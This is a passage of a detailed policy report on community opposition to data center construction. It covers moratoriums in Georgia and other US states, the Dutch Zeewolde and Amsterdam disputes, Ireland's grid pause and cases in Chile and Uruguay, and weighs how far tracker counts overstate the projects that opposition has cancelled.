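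In Douglas County, for example, a moratorium could stop at most 11 of the 25 data center buildings, those still in permit review, and some of those probably already have vested rights. If Georgia copied New York's 50 MW threshold, small projects like the 12 MW one in Marietta would also go ahead. Bottoms has also given developers a reason to file applications before January by announcing a pause months in advance.

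Some opponents see a one-year pause as only a start. WSB-TV reported that residents at the November meeting in South Fulton were grateful for the promise, but only Focal News reported that they called a year too short. The Georgia chapter of the environmental group Sierra Club (2026) wants the pause to last until the state has guardrails in place.

Georgia's legislature usually meets only from January to early spring, so a one-year pause gives it one or two sessions to agree on rules it failed to pass in 2026. If it fails again, the pause will end with the old rules still in force, as happened in Minneapolis. A pause without an end date avoids that problem but is harder to defend in court.

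Either the legislature or the utility commission could write new rules. The Georgia Public Policy Foundation's *The Next Chapter of Data Center Policy in Georgia* points out that a law that stops utilities from shifting data centers' costs onto households would bind future commissioners, while commission rules are easier to adjust as forecasts change. The law would probably reassure residents more, since they mainly fear that officials will weaken protections later.

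### Laws and orders that help developers

West Virginia has gone furthest in overriding local governments. Its House Bill 2014, passed in 2025, bars cities and counties from enforcing ordinances that limit data centers the state has certified as "high impact," so residents may be unable to stop a project even if the entire county commission agrees with them. The law as passed also leaves the host county only 30 percent of the property tax from such a site, while half goes to a fund for cutting the state income tax. That weakens the usual argument that the county gets the revenue in return for bearing the noise.

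The federal government has tried to speed up the steps it controls. In July 2025, President Donald Trump ordered agencies to shorten environmental reviews for large data center projects and to offer federal land for them. The Department of Energy picked four of its own sites, including the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. Local zoning generally cannot block a project that a federal agency builds or approves on federal land. Neighbors can still challenge the approval, as Boulder City, Nevada, did successfully in October.

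In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees interstate transmission, to consider national rules for connecting electricity users above 20 MW to the grid. States have traditionally handled these connections. National rules might shorten the wait for power, but they would not give a developer the right to build on a particular piece of land.

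The White House has been careful about local control, at least formally. In December 2025, Trump ordered a plan for overriding state AI laws but told his advisers to leave out state laws on data center infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms. His administration has also tried to address complaints about electricity costs. In July 2026, the House Energy and Commerce Committee unanimously approved a bill to write protections for ratepayers into federal law.

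A federal survey may provide better information. The law firm Nixon Peabody (2026) reported in May that the Energy Information Administration had tested the survey on 196 companies and planned to make it mandatory nationwide. The survey covers each site's grid power, on-site generation and cooling efficiency. A town would otherwise have to rely on the developer for this information.

### The proposed national moratorium

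Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the AI Data Center Moratorium Act in March 2026, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June. The bill would halt new data centers nationwide. The campaign group Food & Water Watch wants the halt to continue until Congress has passed comprehensive regulations.

In April, *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026* (Krawczyk, 2026) described a national moratorium as far-fetched. The idea has since gained more powerful supporters. On 17 November, leading and newly elected House Democrats called for a national moratorium, according to *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (Times Republican, 2026). One supporter is Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the Energy and Commerce Committee, which could advance such a bill.

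A federal moratorium still has little chance of becoming law soon. The current bills expire when the new Congress begins in January 2027, so supporters will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will have more power in that Congress, but a moratorium would probably need 60 votes in the Senate and then Trump's signature, or two-thirds of both chambers to override his veto. A narrower law on electricity costs is much more likely to pass, since both parties have already voted for one in committee. The call for a moratorium may help such a law pass by making it look moderate to the industry.

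### Local consent and national need

Georgia's outgoing governor, Brian Kemp, argues that data centers will help the country's economy and defense, and that competition with China is "a race we cannot afford to lose" (Bluestein, 2026, *How Brian Kemp became the champion of Georgia’s data center future*). But he also said, "We're not trying to force them where people don't want them." The head of the Georgia Chamber of Commerce is looking for local leaders who want data centers.

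If enough towns volunteer, the country can build its data centers without overriding the towns that refuse. The case for overriding local refusals is stronger for transmission lines, because one county along the route can block a line that serves several states. For data centers, the case would become strong only if nearly every suitable town refused.

Local consent is also an argument against statewide pauses. Bruce Blakeman, the Republican who ran against Hochul, said a community that supports a data center should be free to pursue one. A moratorium in Georgia could stop a project like the one near Kingston, which the city wants for the revenue. Supporters of a pause can reply that Kingston's neighbors share the river, roads and power grid but have no vote in the city's decision.

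A project refused by one town may go to a poorer one. Kemp says poor areas of Georgia are begging for data centers (Hallas, 2026, *Kemp warns Lance Bottoms's anti-data center plan is dangerous for Georgia*). Suppose a data center would do $3 million of harm a year to its neighbors wherever it was built, and would pay the local government $2 million a year. A suburb with a $100 million budget refuses because the payment would increase its budget by only 2 percent, but a town with a $1 million budget accepts because the payment would triple its budget. The harm still exceeds the payment by $1 million a year, but it now falls on people with less money to hire lawyers or move away.

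If the data center paid $4 million instead, the poorer town could compensate the neighbors and still gain. So the terms matter more than whether the project moves. A poor town bargaining alone will often accept bad terms, because it knows the developer can go to the next county.

Statewide minimum standards for noise, water and payments would reduce that pressure, because developers could not avoid them by moving elsewhere in the state. Pennsylvania comes closest to this by combining standards with a local veto. In Virginia, then-governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed a more modest bill that would have made applicants assess noise and effects on water, according to MultiState's *State Data Center Policy 101* (2025).

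A developer can avoid one state's standards by building in another, and households that share a regional grid may pay higher bills whichever state it chooses. National standards would apply in every state, though companies could still build abroad.

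## Opposition in Europe, Latin America and elsewhere

Opponents outside the United States can seldom put a data center to a public vote. In the best-documented cases, they stopped or changed projects through a state that owned part of the site, a grid operator that feared blackouts, an environmental permit, or a lawsuit to obtain documents. The means available to them seem to have mattered at least as much as the number of protesters.

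### Aragon and the NPR report

*See how Big Tech is transforming Spain's landscape* (Sherlock, 2026) covers one of the disputed places, Aragon, a drought-stricken region of northeast Spain that has attracted several American technology companies. Amazon is building a data center at Cuarte and 30 data center buildings altogether, according to papers it filed with the regional government.

Residents of Aragon object to the data centers' electricity use, noise and heat. They also say the government has taken land from unwilling owners for the data centers and their supporting infrastructure. Some landowners there are on the same side as their neighbors, whereas in most US disputes the landowner is a willing seller whose interests conflict with the neighbors'.

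The regional government has offered tax breaks to Amazon, Microsoft and other companies, so it apparently expects the investment to be worth more than the lost tax. Officials in Talavera de la Reina, southwest of Madrid, similarly present a planned hyperscale data center as a way to revive a stagnant area that is losing people. That argument is stronger in a shrinking region than in a rich suburb, but data centers may create fewer permanent jobs than hoped. If each of Amazon's 30 buildings employed about 50 people, as a typical one in Virginia does, the total would be about 1,500.

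Environmental groups, including Tu Nube Seca Mi Río ("your cloud dries my river"), have sued over Amazon's data centers in Aragon. They call the case the first of its kind in Spain and are crowdfunding it, according to PulseAugur's *Spanish environmental groups sue data center over water and energy use*. That article is a machine-written summary of a single source, so it is weak evidence about the legal arguments.

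Aurora Gómez of Tu Nube Seca Mi Río says that even Spanish mayors have learned of projects only after companies reached agreements with regional governments. Her account appears in *How to Resist Data Centers*, a guide for European communities by AlgorithmWatch, which studies the social effects of automated systems. Residents in Georgia who hear about a project late can blame their council, but in the cases Gómez describes, the council also heard late, and persuading it might not change anything.

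### The protests of 6 and 7 November

Stop Dirty Data Centres, the coalition behind the November protests, grew quickly. On 14 October it had more than 40 groups in eight countries, according to Climática's *David suma fuerzas frente a Goliat* (2026). Just before the protests, its coordinator, Owen Espley, told Jahangir for *Europe's AI Ambitions Meet the Data Center Backlash* (2026) that it had 103 organizations in 16 countries and 85 planned actions.

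ABC News' *Protesters break into Microsoft data center site in Amsterdam* (2026) puts the number of countries at 15, perhaps because one country had a member group but no protest. The Firewall's *Datahonger van Big Tech leidt ook in Nederland tot meer datacenters* (2026) counts protests in 44 places, about half the number of planned actions, though one place could host several actions.

Some of the protests were tiny, including one in Berlin, where a dozen people gathered outside a data center on the Friday. On 10 October, more than 1,000 people, including representatives of about 40 local committees, had met in Milan to demand a moratorium and a national strategy.

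The most serious confrontation was in Amsterdam's western port area, where protesters broke into the construction site of a Microsoft data center, and some climbed a crane and set off flares. *Days of Action against data centers* (Turki, 2026) reported hundreds of protesters and up to 200 arrests. The group that called the action, Geef Tegengas ("push back"), had already occupied a Microsoft site in the city on 12 June, probably the same one, according to *Bouw Amsterdams Microsoft-datacenter verstoord* (Monterie, 2026). Microsoft said it respected peaceful protest but did not condone unlawful or dangerous actions.

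Many of these protesters object to how a data center may be used as well as to where it is built, and quieter fans or a dry cooler would not address objections to its use. Pro-Palestinian activists joined the Amsterdam action because Microsoft has sold cloud services to the Israeli military. The coalition's call to action, Stop Dirty Data Centres' *Basta de centros de datos*, covers water, housing and electricity bills, but also surveillance, war and the effect of chatbots on young people's mental health.

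### The demand for a moratorium and the EU's plans

The groups share one demand, a Europe-wide moratorium on new large data centers until there is a democratic way to decide which ones Europe needs. The European Commission instead wants to triple the EU's data center capacity. According to Turki (2026) in *Too Fast, Too Big*, the Commission's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would create zones where permits could take no more than 12 months and data centers would get faster environmental assessments.

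The Commission argues that Europe needs the capacity for its technological independence. The EU has about 9 GW, less than a quarter of the US total, so even tripling it would leave the EU below the current US level. Nikolas Becker of the German Informatics Society thinks Europe was right not to rush. He told Turki that Europe needs data centers for its independence, but should first decide what it wants to use AI for and then build what that requires.

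*The Case for a Temporary Moratorium on Large Data Centers in Europe* (Thorne, Gomez Delgado et al., 2026), written by four organizers of the campaign, replies that the Commission has not shown why capacity must triple or how companies use what they already have. Max Schulze of Leitmotiv, a Dutch digital rights group, estimates that about 30 percent of existing capacity is in use in the Netherlands and 35 percent in Germany.

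According to SOMO's *EU's data centre expansion will fast-track profits and power*, Leitmotiv's Dutch research compared the electricity that data centers use with the grid capacity they have reserved, so these percentages do not necessarily mean that two-thirds of the servers are idle. Low use does not prove low demand either, because operators fill their connections gradually. But reserved capacity can keep homes and factories waiting for a connection, which is a good reason to make companies use it or give it up.

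The independence argument also depends on who rents the data center. If Microsoft rents all of it, Europe gains a data center but not a European supplier. The Dutch government says customers create the dependence when they choose a provider, wherever the servers are. According to *Kabinet blijft vaag over uitbreiding datacenters in Nederland* (Monterie, 2026), the government supports the Commission's target but has not explained how much the Netherlands would contribute.

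### Zeewolde and the Dutch limits

In early 2021, Meta announced plans for five server halls on 166 hectares (410 acres) outside Zeewolde, a Dutch town. The site would have drawn 200 MW and been the country's largest data center. Opponents petitioned and put up posters, and 20 activists from the climate group Extinction Rebellion occupied the public hall of the council building days before the vote. The council approved the project in December 2021.

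The state owned part of the land, so opponents' allies in parliament also pressed ministers not to sell it, and the Senate paused the sale, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Facebook parent Meta officially kills Zeewolde data center after pushback*. A party that opposed the project then won a council majority in local elections. The government declined to sell, and Meta canceled the project in 2022. In September 2023, the Council of State, a Dutch administrative court, struck down the zoning plan, so another company cannot revive the project either, according to NL Times' *Court strikes down Meta's data center plans in Zeewolde* (2023).

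The municipality thought the debate had been unfair, and a spokeswoman told Computer Weekly that she could not get the media to cover the project's benefits. She may have been right about the coverage, but voters chose the new council after more than a year of argument.

The dispute also led to national limits. In February 2022, the government temporarily banned new hyperscale data centers in nearly all of the country, and lasting rules took effect in January 2024. They did not stop the Microsoft project in Amsterdam:

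| Date | National rules | Amsterdam site |
|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | None for hyperscale sites | The city grants a building permit |
| February 2022 | A temporary ban begins | – |
| April 2022 | The ban continues | The developer applies for environmental permits |
| January 2024 | Lasting limits take effect | – |
| July 2025 | The limits continue | The province grants the environmental permits |

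Critics say the developer, Pure DC, got around the ban because the project is three smaller data centers on paper (Gore-Langton, *Activists occupy site of Microsoft data centre in Amsterdam*, 2026). In written answers to parliament, the housing minister gave different reasons for why the ban does not apply (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van de leden Kostić en Teunissen*, 2026). The city had granted the building permit before the ban, and the rules apply only to sites that have both more than 10 hectares (25 acres) of built floor area and a connection of at least 70 MW. The three towers together have a 99 MW connection but less than 10 hectares of floor area.

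Splitting the project would have done little to avoid the 2022 ban, which treated buildings that work together as one data center, according to CMS's *Netherlands prohibits creating hyperscale data centres until national guidelines are passed*. The larger gap is that the rules cover only sites that exceed both the size and power limits, so a compact building is exempt however much power it uses.

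Geef Tegengas says the site will use as much electricity as all of Amsterdam's households and delay the construction of 30,000 homes. The first claim is plausible. The Firewall equates 134 MW with the use of almost half a million Dutch households. At that rate, the site's 99 MW, used around the clock, would supply up to 370,000 households, and Amsterdam has more than 900,000 people. A Dutch press report that the site will use as much electricity as the whole city is probably wrong, because the city's total includes its businesses.

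The minister did not confirm the number of homes but acknowledged that the data center takes grid capacity from other projects. The developer reserved that capacity before the grid ran short, and the government says it cannot now be reassigned. Housing has since gained priority for new connections, while ordinary commercial data centers have not. As with vested rights in Arizona and Georgia, the new rule protects residents only from future projects.

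Another Amsterdam dispute concerns a data center planned by the US company Equinix, whose permit is still a draft. In July 2026, during a very hot summer, the draft showed that the center would need 1.1 billion liters (290 million gallons) of drinking water a year when completed in 2036. Dylan Bakker, who grew up in the area, urged people on Instagram to object, and the authority received more than 400 objections by the August deadline.

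At its average draw of 89 MW, the site would take in about 1.4 liters of water per kilowatt-hour. On average, data centers evaporate three-quarters of the water they take in. If this site does the same, its consumption would be toward the high end of the company averages that Han and colleagues compiled. The objectors therefore have good reason to ask whether Equinix could cool the building with less water.

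### Ireland's grid pause

In 2021, the grid operator paused new data center connections around Dublin for engineering reasons. Rogers contrasts this with Zeewolde in the Netherlands, where campaigners had won over parliament. Nobody had voted for the Irish pause, so opponents had no political victory to defend when it ended in December 2025.

The rules that replaced it generally require new data centers to have enough generation or storage, on site or nearby, to cover their demand, and operators may well choose gas to supply that power reliably. After a transition period, the data centers must also match 80 percent of their yearly electricity use with new Irish renewable power. Friends of the Irish Environment, Friends of the Earth Ireland and the legal group ClientEarth are suing to overturn these rules. Rosi Leonard, who leads the data center campaign at Friends of the Earth Ireland, told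 Jahangir that people are worried about electricity bills and long-term dependence on gas.

Data centers' share of Irish electricity rose from 14 percent in 2021 to 23 percent in 2025 and could reach 31 percent by 2034, according to one forecast. The pause on new connections did not stop this growth because the pause covered only the Dublin area, and sites that already had a connection could keep adding servers.

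A grid constraint can stop projects that a council would approve, and it does not depend on who wins the next election. But it lasts only until the grid operator has enough power or the developer supplies its own, and residents' complaints about noise or land then have no more influence than before. Leonard said that communities near planned sites had become much better organized in the past year, which could give them more influence over the next round of projects.

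### Google in Chile and Uruguay

In Chile and Uruguay, opponents focused on water. Santiago residents fought a Google data center because of its effect on the city's overstretched aquifer. In February 2024, an environmental court partly reversed the project's permit so that the review would consider how climate change affects the aquifer. That September, Google said it would reapply with an air-cooled design. Rogers reports that residents halted a second Google project in nearby Quilicura.

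Campaigners in Uruguay had to go to court in 2022 to find out how much water Google's planned data center would use. Their case revealed a figure of two million gallons of drinking water a day, nearly 60 percent more than the evaporative 200 MW site in the earlier water calculation, and the local supply was under severe strain. Google went ahead only after it agreed to make the project smaller and cool it without water.

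The lawsuit produced a figure that people could compare with their own supply, and this seems to have made the data center's original design impossible to defend. The lawsuit did not itself block the project, and the result was a compromise in which Uruguay still got the investment.

An EU confidentiality clause also keeps campaigners from seeing the environmental impact of individual data centers, and 35 members of the European Parliament have called it unlawful, according to Joyner and Schmidt (2026) in *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*. The newsroom Lighthouse Reports has filed a legal challenge under the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on public access to environmental information. If the challenge succeeds, residents across the EU could get these figures without having to sue over each project, as the Uruguayans did.

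### Brazil, Canada and Australia

In Brazil, the Indigenous Anacé people oppose a data center in an area with repeated droughts. The developer says its water recycling system will not affect the community. But Nation Thailand reported that when construction began, trucks drew water from a lake that residents use for fishing and washing clothes. Prosecutors examined whether officials had rushed the permits.

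The first dispute was about water for construction rather than cooling, as in Fayette County, Georgia, and in Tucson. The developer's claim about recycling may be true but irrelevant to what the community saw. An agreement that covers only the finished building leaves out the construction years, when neighbors first form an opinion of the company.

In northern Alberta, Canada, the main complaint was a lack of consultation. In January 2025, Chief Sheldon Sunshine of the Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation opposed Wonder Valley, a proposed data center campus with its own gas power, in an open letter to the province's premier. He objected that the government had promoted the project without properly consulting the nation, which has treaty rights in the area. Those rights give opponents a legal argument that most neighbors of a data center lack, because Canadian governments have a constitutional duty to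 consult Indigenous peoples before making decisions that could affect their rights.

Opposition in Australia is partly national. Greenpeace wants a moratorium there, while community groups such as Tomorrow Movement organize against major projects.

### What activists learn from one another

Activists were cooperating across borders well before the NPR report. Sebastián Lehuedé, the researcher who told Euronews in 2024 that a movement was taking shape, has described moderating an earlier meeting at the University of Cambridge where activists from Europe and the Americas discussed their goals and difficulties. According to Euronews, he found that most of those involved had campaigned for other causes or had links with climate and digital rights groups. Such groups already had international contacts, which may explain how more than 60 organizations joined the European coalition in about three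 weeks.

Uruguayan campaigners used the slogan "No es sequía, es saqueo" ("It's not drought, it's pillage"), which is also the name of one of the groups suing over Amazon's data centers in Aragon, Spain.

Opponents also share practical knowledge. On 7 November, more than 130 people met in Berlin to connect German groups. Turki reported that some groups work through council meetings, while others use blockades or sabotage. Caro Weber, a spokesperson for the protest in Berlin the day before, called it the start of a wider movement like the one in the United States.

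Opponents in different countries also face the same companies, which may help them more than sharing tactics does. After Google agreed to cool a data center in Uruguay without water, Chileans could ask why it needed water in Santiago. Google later made the same change there. The Chilean court had its own reasons, so the Uruguayan case may not have influenced the result, but a company that makes a concession in one country will find it harder to call the same thing impossible in another.

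Legal and political circumstances are much harder to copy. The Zeewolde campaign succeeded partly because Meta needed land from the state, and opponents of a project on private farmland can't lobby the state to refuse a sale. A Spanish village can't use an American-style referendum unless Spanish law lets residents call one. Activists elsewhere can follow Zeewolde's example by looking for a second decision-maker after losing the first vote, but they have to find one within their own country's political system.

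### Where opposition is weak

Public protest is still less widespread in Europe than in the United States. Shah counted 142 protests in the US on a single day in July, compared with the Firewall's 44 places. The gap may reflect how developed the movements are more than public opinion of data centers. Gómez told Jahangir that her group had spent four years traveling to very small places in Spain to build awareness.

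During the Berlin protest, a passerby told Turki, "I didn't know there was a data center here!" The two campuses there will have more than 100 MW of computing capacity, but they have no eye-catching signs. Silence from their neighbors is poor evidence of consent, because people can't object to a building they haven't noticed. The passerby's surprise does suggest that the data centers haven't disturbed that person much, which is a point in the operators' favor.

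Residents in some places may stay quiet because they expect to benefit. This is most plausible where a project brings jobs to a declining area, as officials promise in Talavera de la Reina. To tell acceptance from resignation, a researcher would need to know whether residents had heard about the project before the decision and whether they thought objecting could change it.

China and the Gulf states restrict public protest so tightly that readers can infer almost nothing about local opinion from its absence. Protest counts there are therefore not comparable with those in Europe or the United States. Foreign reporters may also miss small disputes covered only in local-language media.

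A survey offers some evidence of what people who do not protest think. The polling company Savanta questioned 5,032 adults in Germany, Ireland, Spain, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and AlgorithmWatch (2025) published the results. Seventy-two percent supported allowing new data centers only if they met a condition. Campaign groups commissioned the poll, so the wording may have favored their position. Support for a condition is different from support for a ban, and the result resembles the American polls in which guarantees made data centers more acceptable.

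The EU's proposed 12-month permits could make opposition less visible without reducing it. Fabian Halfer, an urban researcher at the Berlin protest, told Turki that planning is the stage when communities "can engage and make a difference." The Commission would shorten that stage in the zones where it wants data centers built fastest. If residents there learn about projects as late as those in South Fulton did, many will first object after construction has started.

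## How much construction the opposition has stopped, delayed or moved

Local opposition has stopped dozens of US data centers since 2024 and delayed many others. Canceled projects probably amount to a few percent of the capacity developers might realistically build, and some rejected projects later went ahead in a different form or place. The effect on data centers opening in 2026 seems very small. It could be larger from about 2028, when many of the sites now in dispute would have opened.

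### The main counts

Data Center Watch, a research project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs, publishes the largest totals of projects that local opposition has blocked or delayed. It lists 45 projects worth $68 billion for the second quarter of 2026, down from 75 worth about $130 billion in the first quarter, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Data Center Watch also counts opposition groups. Their number more than doubled in the first quarter, from 396 to 833 (Fortune, 2026), and reached 843 in the second, with at least one group in every state except Hawaii.

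Heatmap Pro, the research service of the climate and energy news outlet Heatmap, counts only cancellations. It found six in 2024 and 25 in 2025, and the 25 would have used at least 4.7 GW, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026). Heatmap's *Local Opposition to Data Centers Explodes in 2026* (2026) reports that the first quarter of 2026 set another record.

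Relae, a climate consultancy formerly called Carbon Direct, counted 16 AI data centers that opposition canceled or stalled in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier (Johnson, 2026, *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*). McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*, puts the planned investment at $64 billion. The number doubled partly because the third quarter of 2025 was quiet. Relae had earlier counted 21 cancellations in the second half of that year, so if seven came in the third quarter, 14 came in the fourth, only two fewer than in the latest quarter.

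These organizations also have to decide whether opposition caused a project to fail. *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (Gutierrez, 2026) explains how Relae chose the 46 projects on its list as of mid-May. Each had an announced load of at least 100 MW or a developer that described it as serving AI. Opposition also had to be a primary or substantial cause of the outcome, which excludes projects that failed for other reasons, such as trouble getting a grid connection.

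That rule is sensible but hard to apply. In 20 of the 46 cases the developer withdrew before a formal vote, and a developer may have several reasons for withdrawing but disclose only one. It may cite local opposition when it failed to find a tenant, or market conditions when it expected to lose the vote. Fortune reported that the developer of a 250 MW project in Wake County, North Carolina, cited zoning changes. Whether that case counts as opposition depends on why officials changed the zoning.

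Outsiders cannot easily check Data Center Watch's decisions, because it publishes short summaries and sells the project-level data. Heatmap describes its projects as canceled "after pushback," which does not quite establish that pushback caused the cancellations.

The counts are not fully independent either. Gutierrez drew on the other two, and Relae's totals for 2024 and 2025 match Heatmap's exactly. All three organizations also have a commercial interest in the subject. Data Center Watch and Heatmap sell data about opposition, and Relae advises developers.

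The Uptime Institute, which advises data center operators, gives a much lower count in *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026). By February, it had identified four cancellations in 2026 and four more projects that were unlikely to go ahead. Data Center Watch's count of 75 is higher partly because it covers the whole quarter, but probably mostly because it includes delays.

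### Why the dollar totals mislead

Headline totals often combine delayed projects with cancelled ones. Data Center Watch's first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, separated the two. Over two years, opposition had blocked $18 billion of projects and delayed another $46 billion, so developers could still have built nearly three-quarters of the total. The free summary in Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) gives only a combined figure.

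Relae's list also combines them, with 14 stalled projects and three that developers withdrew and revised. One of the 46 is Project Blue, near Tucson, where work had started by spring 2026.

The dollar values do not all measure the same thing. Gutierrez lists an Amazon project in Warrenton, Virginia, at $39 million, which is only the cost of the land. The $8.85 billion for a campus in Pittsylvania County, Virginia, appears to include a 3,500 MW gas plant. The report's summary credits opposition with canceling more than $170 billion of investment, but the main text gives a range of $137 billion to $172 billion and includes stalled projects. Relae's total since 2024 has now reached about $271 billion. (Johnson gives it as $271 million, evidently a slip, since the third quarter alone came to $64 billion.)

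Developers would never have built some of these projects, even without opposition. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) describes Data City, a proposed 5 GW campus whose first 300 MW was supposed to open in 2026. They found no news of it since the announcement and no sign of work in satellite images. If a council had rejected Data City, a tracker could have added billions of dollars to its total for blocked projects, although construction was already unlikely.

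One data center can also appear in the totals more than once. Suppose a company wants one $5 billion campus and applies in three counties. Two refuse and the third approves. A tracker could record $10 billion of blocked investment, although the company builds the whole campus.

Data Center Watch's totals for the first half of 2026 add up to $198 billion, more than a quarter of the roughly $700 billion that the IEA's figures imply for the largest technology companies' capital spending this year. Knuhtsen and colleagues wrote in June that their forecast for the end of 2026 had changed in six months by only about 1 percent for data centers that the largest companies build themselves, and by less than 5 percent for those they rent. If $198 billion of construction had disappeared from 2026, forecasts of new capacity should have fallen sharply.

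SemiAnalysis, which published the article, sells this forecast to investors and technology companies, so it has an interest in showing that free estimates are wrong. *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring*, from Industrial Info Resources, supports the article's general point, but that company also sells project data.

### The canceled megawatts in proportion

Megawatts are a better measure than dollars, but the share of capacity that opposition has canceled still depends heavily on the total used for comparison. The table compares the 4.7 GW that Heatmap counted as canceled in 2025 with several totals. The figures for 2026 come from the data firm Sightline Climate, the forecast for 2030 from S&P Global's *Data center opposition gains momentum as power demand spikes* (2026), the forecast for 2035 from the research firm BloombergNEF, and the last row from Knuhtsen and colleagues.

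| Denominator | GW | 4.7 GW as a share |
|---|---|---|
| US capacity due in 2026 and under construction | 5 | 94% |
| All US capacity due in 2026 | 12 | 39% |
| Forecast data center demand, 2035 | 106 | 4% |
| Forecast data center demand, 2030 | 167 | 3% |
| US requests for large grid connections | More than 1,000 | Less than 0.5% |

The 94 percent figure is much too high. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, the two largest technology companies alone have more than 5 GW under construction. The comparison is also unfair, because most canceled projects were still proposals, and many proposals fail for reasons other than local opposition.

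The last row understates the effect because companies request far more connections than they will use. In April 2026 the Texas grid operator was assessing more than 410 GW of requests from large users, although the state's record demand is about 85 GW. Data centers accounted for over 87 percent of the requested capacity. Knuhtsen and colleagues consider 311 GW of the data center requests "phantom" demand, which leaves about 46 GW, or 13 percent of those requests. If the same share is credible nationwide, credible requests total about 130 GW, and the projects canceled in 2025 equal 3 to 4 percent of that.

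The true share could be higher, because 4.7 GW is a minimum. Only 15 of the 46 projects on Relae's list disclosed their capacity, which totaled 8.2 GW. If Heatmap's figure is equally incomplete, and projects with undisclosed capacity are as large on average as the others, the canceled capacity would be about 14 GW, or 11 percent of the credible requests. Projects that don't disclose their capacity are probably smaller on average, so 11 percent is likely too high.

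The share of projects affected also depends on which projects are counted. The 25 cancellations in 2025 equal less than 1 percent of the roughly 3,000 US data centers planned or under construction. But the projects that Data Center Watch listed as blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2026 equal more than half of the large developments it began tracking that quarter. TechSpot takes this as evidence that resistance affects a large share of proposals, but a group that studies opposition is likely to track projects that face it.

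### What happened to refused projects

Developers often continue with their plans after a proposal for one site is refused. Knuhtsen and colleagues write that developers increasingly withdraw before a vote to avoid a public rejection that other counties could cite. These developers then try a friendlier place, submit a new design, or look for former industrial sites and land outside city limits, where they need fewer approvals.

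Some refusals seem to last. In Peculiar, Missouri, the board of aldermen voted 6–0 in April 2024 to rezone land for the $1.5 billion Project Harper. Six months later, after a dispute over non-disclosure agreements, the board unanimously removed data centers from the zoning code.

Other developers stayed in the area. Tract withdrew its $14 billion Project Range, west of Phoenix, in April 2024 after planners in Goodyear and Buckeye objected, but a few months later it announced a larger campus in Buckeye. Relae still lists the $14 billion as blocked.

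Google withdrew its proposal for a data center in Franklin Township, Indianapolis, minutes before the decisive council vote in September 2025. Withdrawing let it reapply after three months instead of the year it would have had to wait after a denial.

San Marcos, Texas, turned down the Mayberry project in 2025. The developer returned with stricter promises on water, but the city council rejected the project again, 5–2, in February 2026. In April, the county let a different developer, CloudBurst, go ahead with a campus worth more than $10 billion, so the San Marcos area could still get a large data center.

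Developers can also overcome a refusal by suing. Saline Township, Michigan, refused to rezone farmland for a data center but settled after the developer sued, and the project went ahead (Fortune, 2026). TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community* (2026) reports that more developers are now fighting back and that some have won.

Opposition can also change a data center's design. Project Blue's developer gave up water cooling, as did Google in Santiago, Chile. Residents who mainly worried about water got much of what they wanted, although a tracker may count the result as a blocked project and the developer may count it as a success.

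Moves to another state or country are harder to document because a company that owns land in many places can expand at one site without announcing that it has given up on another.

Developers may also find it harder to move to the next town. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium in June 2026 after Google proposed a $2 billion data center in neighboring Hermantown, Minnesota, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026). Independence County, Arkansas, has halted data centers through 2031, although nobody had proposed one there.

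### Whether projects moved to poorer places

Developers that lose in well-organized suburbs have an obvious reason to try places with less money for lawyers. But the evidence that they do is indirect, because the trackers do not match refused projects with the sites that replaced them.

Gutierrez looked at who lives within three miles of the 46 sites on Relae's list. Median household income was about $82,000, slightly above the national figure of $77,000. Only two sites were in areas in the top fifth of the country for low-income residents, and only four were in areas in the top fifth for people of color. If the sites were spread evenly across the country's neighborhoods, about nine would fall in each group.

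The report concludes that the communities most likely to suffer from data centers are almost absent from the record of successful opposition. However, the list contains only projects that opponents stopped or stalled, so it does not show how often poorer communities face a proposal, or how often they fight one and lose. Developers also often choose suburban and rural land, where residents may differ from the national average for reasons unrelated to opposition. A proper test would compare these 46 sites with proposals that officials approved.

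The poorest community on the list, near Project Blue, has a median income below $50,000. Work on the project has started, so it is a weak example of a community that kept a data center out.

The cases above suggest that developers look mainly for easier approvals. Tract found another site nearby, and Project Blue went ahead outside Tucson's city limits. Places with weaker rules may also be poorer, but these cases are too few to show whether that is typical.

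### What companies and analysts say about the risk

Companies now treat opposition as a business risk. In a securities filing in October 2025, Microsoft listed community opposition and local moratoriums among the things that could delay its infrastructure. Companies publish such lists partly to protect themselves from investor lawsuits, so the filing shows that Microsoft considers the risk real but not how much it expects to lose.

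The credit rating agency Moody's considers chip shortages a more acute near-term limit than local opposition, Fortune reported in May 2026. Data centers were on course to use nearly half of the world's memory chip supply. Moody's earns fees from companies whose debt it rates, but missing a serious risk would damage its reputation. Fortune put blocked projects at 8 to 20 percent of one year's capital spending by the largest companies and called this significant but "not structural." The effect on any one year is smaller because the projects' cost would have been spread over several years.

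Some widely repeated warnings about construction delays combine opposition with other causes. In February, Sightline Climate found that up to 11 GW of capacity due worldwide in 2026 showed no sign of construction, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). In July, Patrizio (2026) repeated in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* that as much as half of the year's capacity could be late. The causes Sightline gives include power constraints and equipment shortages, so opposition does not explain the whole delay.

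Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that opposition "rarely kills a capitalized project of this scale outright" but can cause costly delays of months. Their main example is a campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, that STACK Infrastructure is developing for Oracle. The original plan relied on on-site gas turbines. After about 7,155 public comments, the state ordered a hearing and moved its decision on the air permits from April to July 2026.

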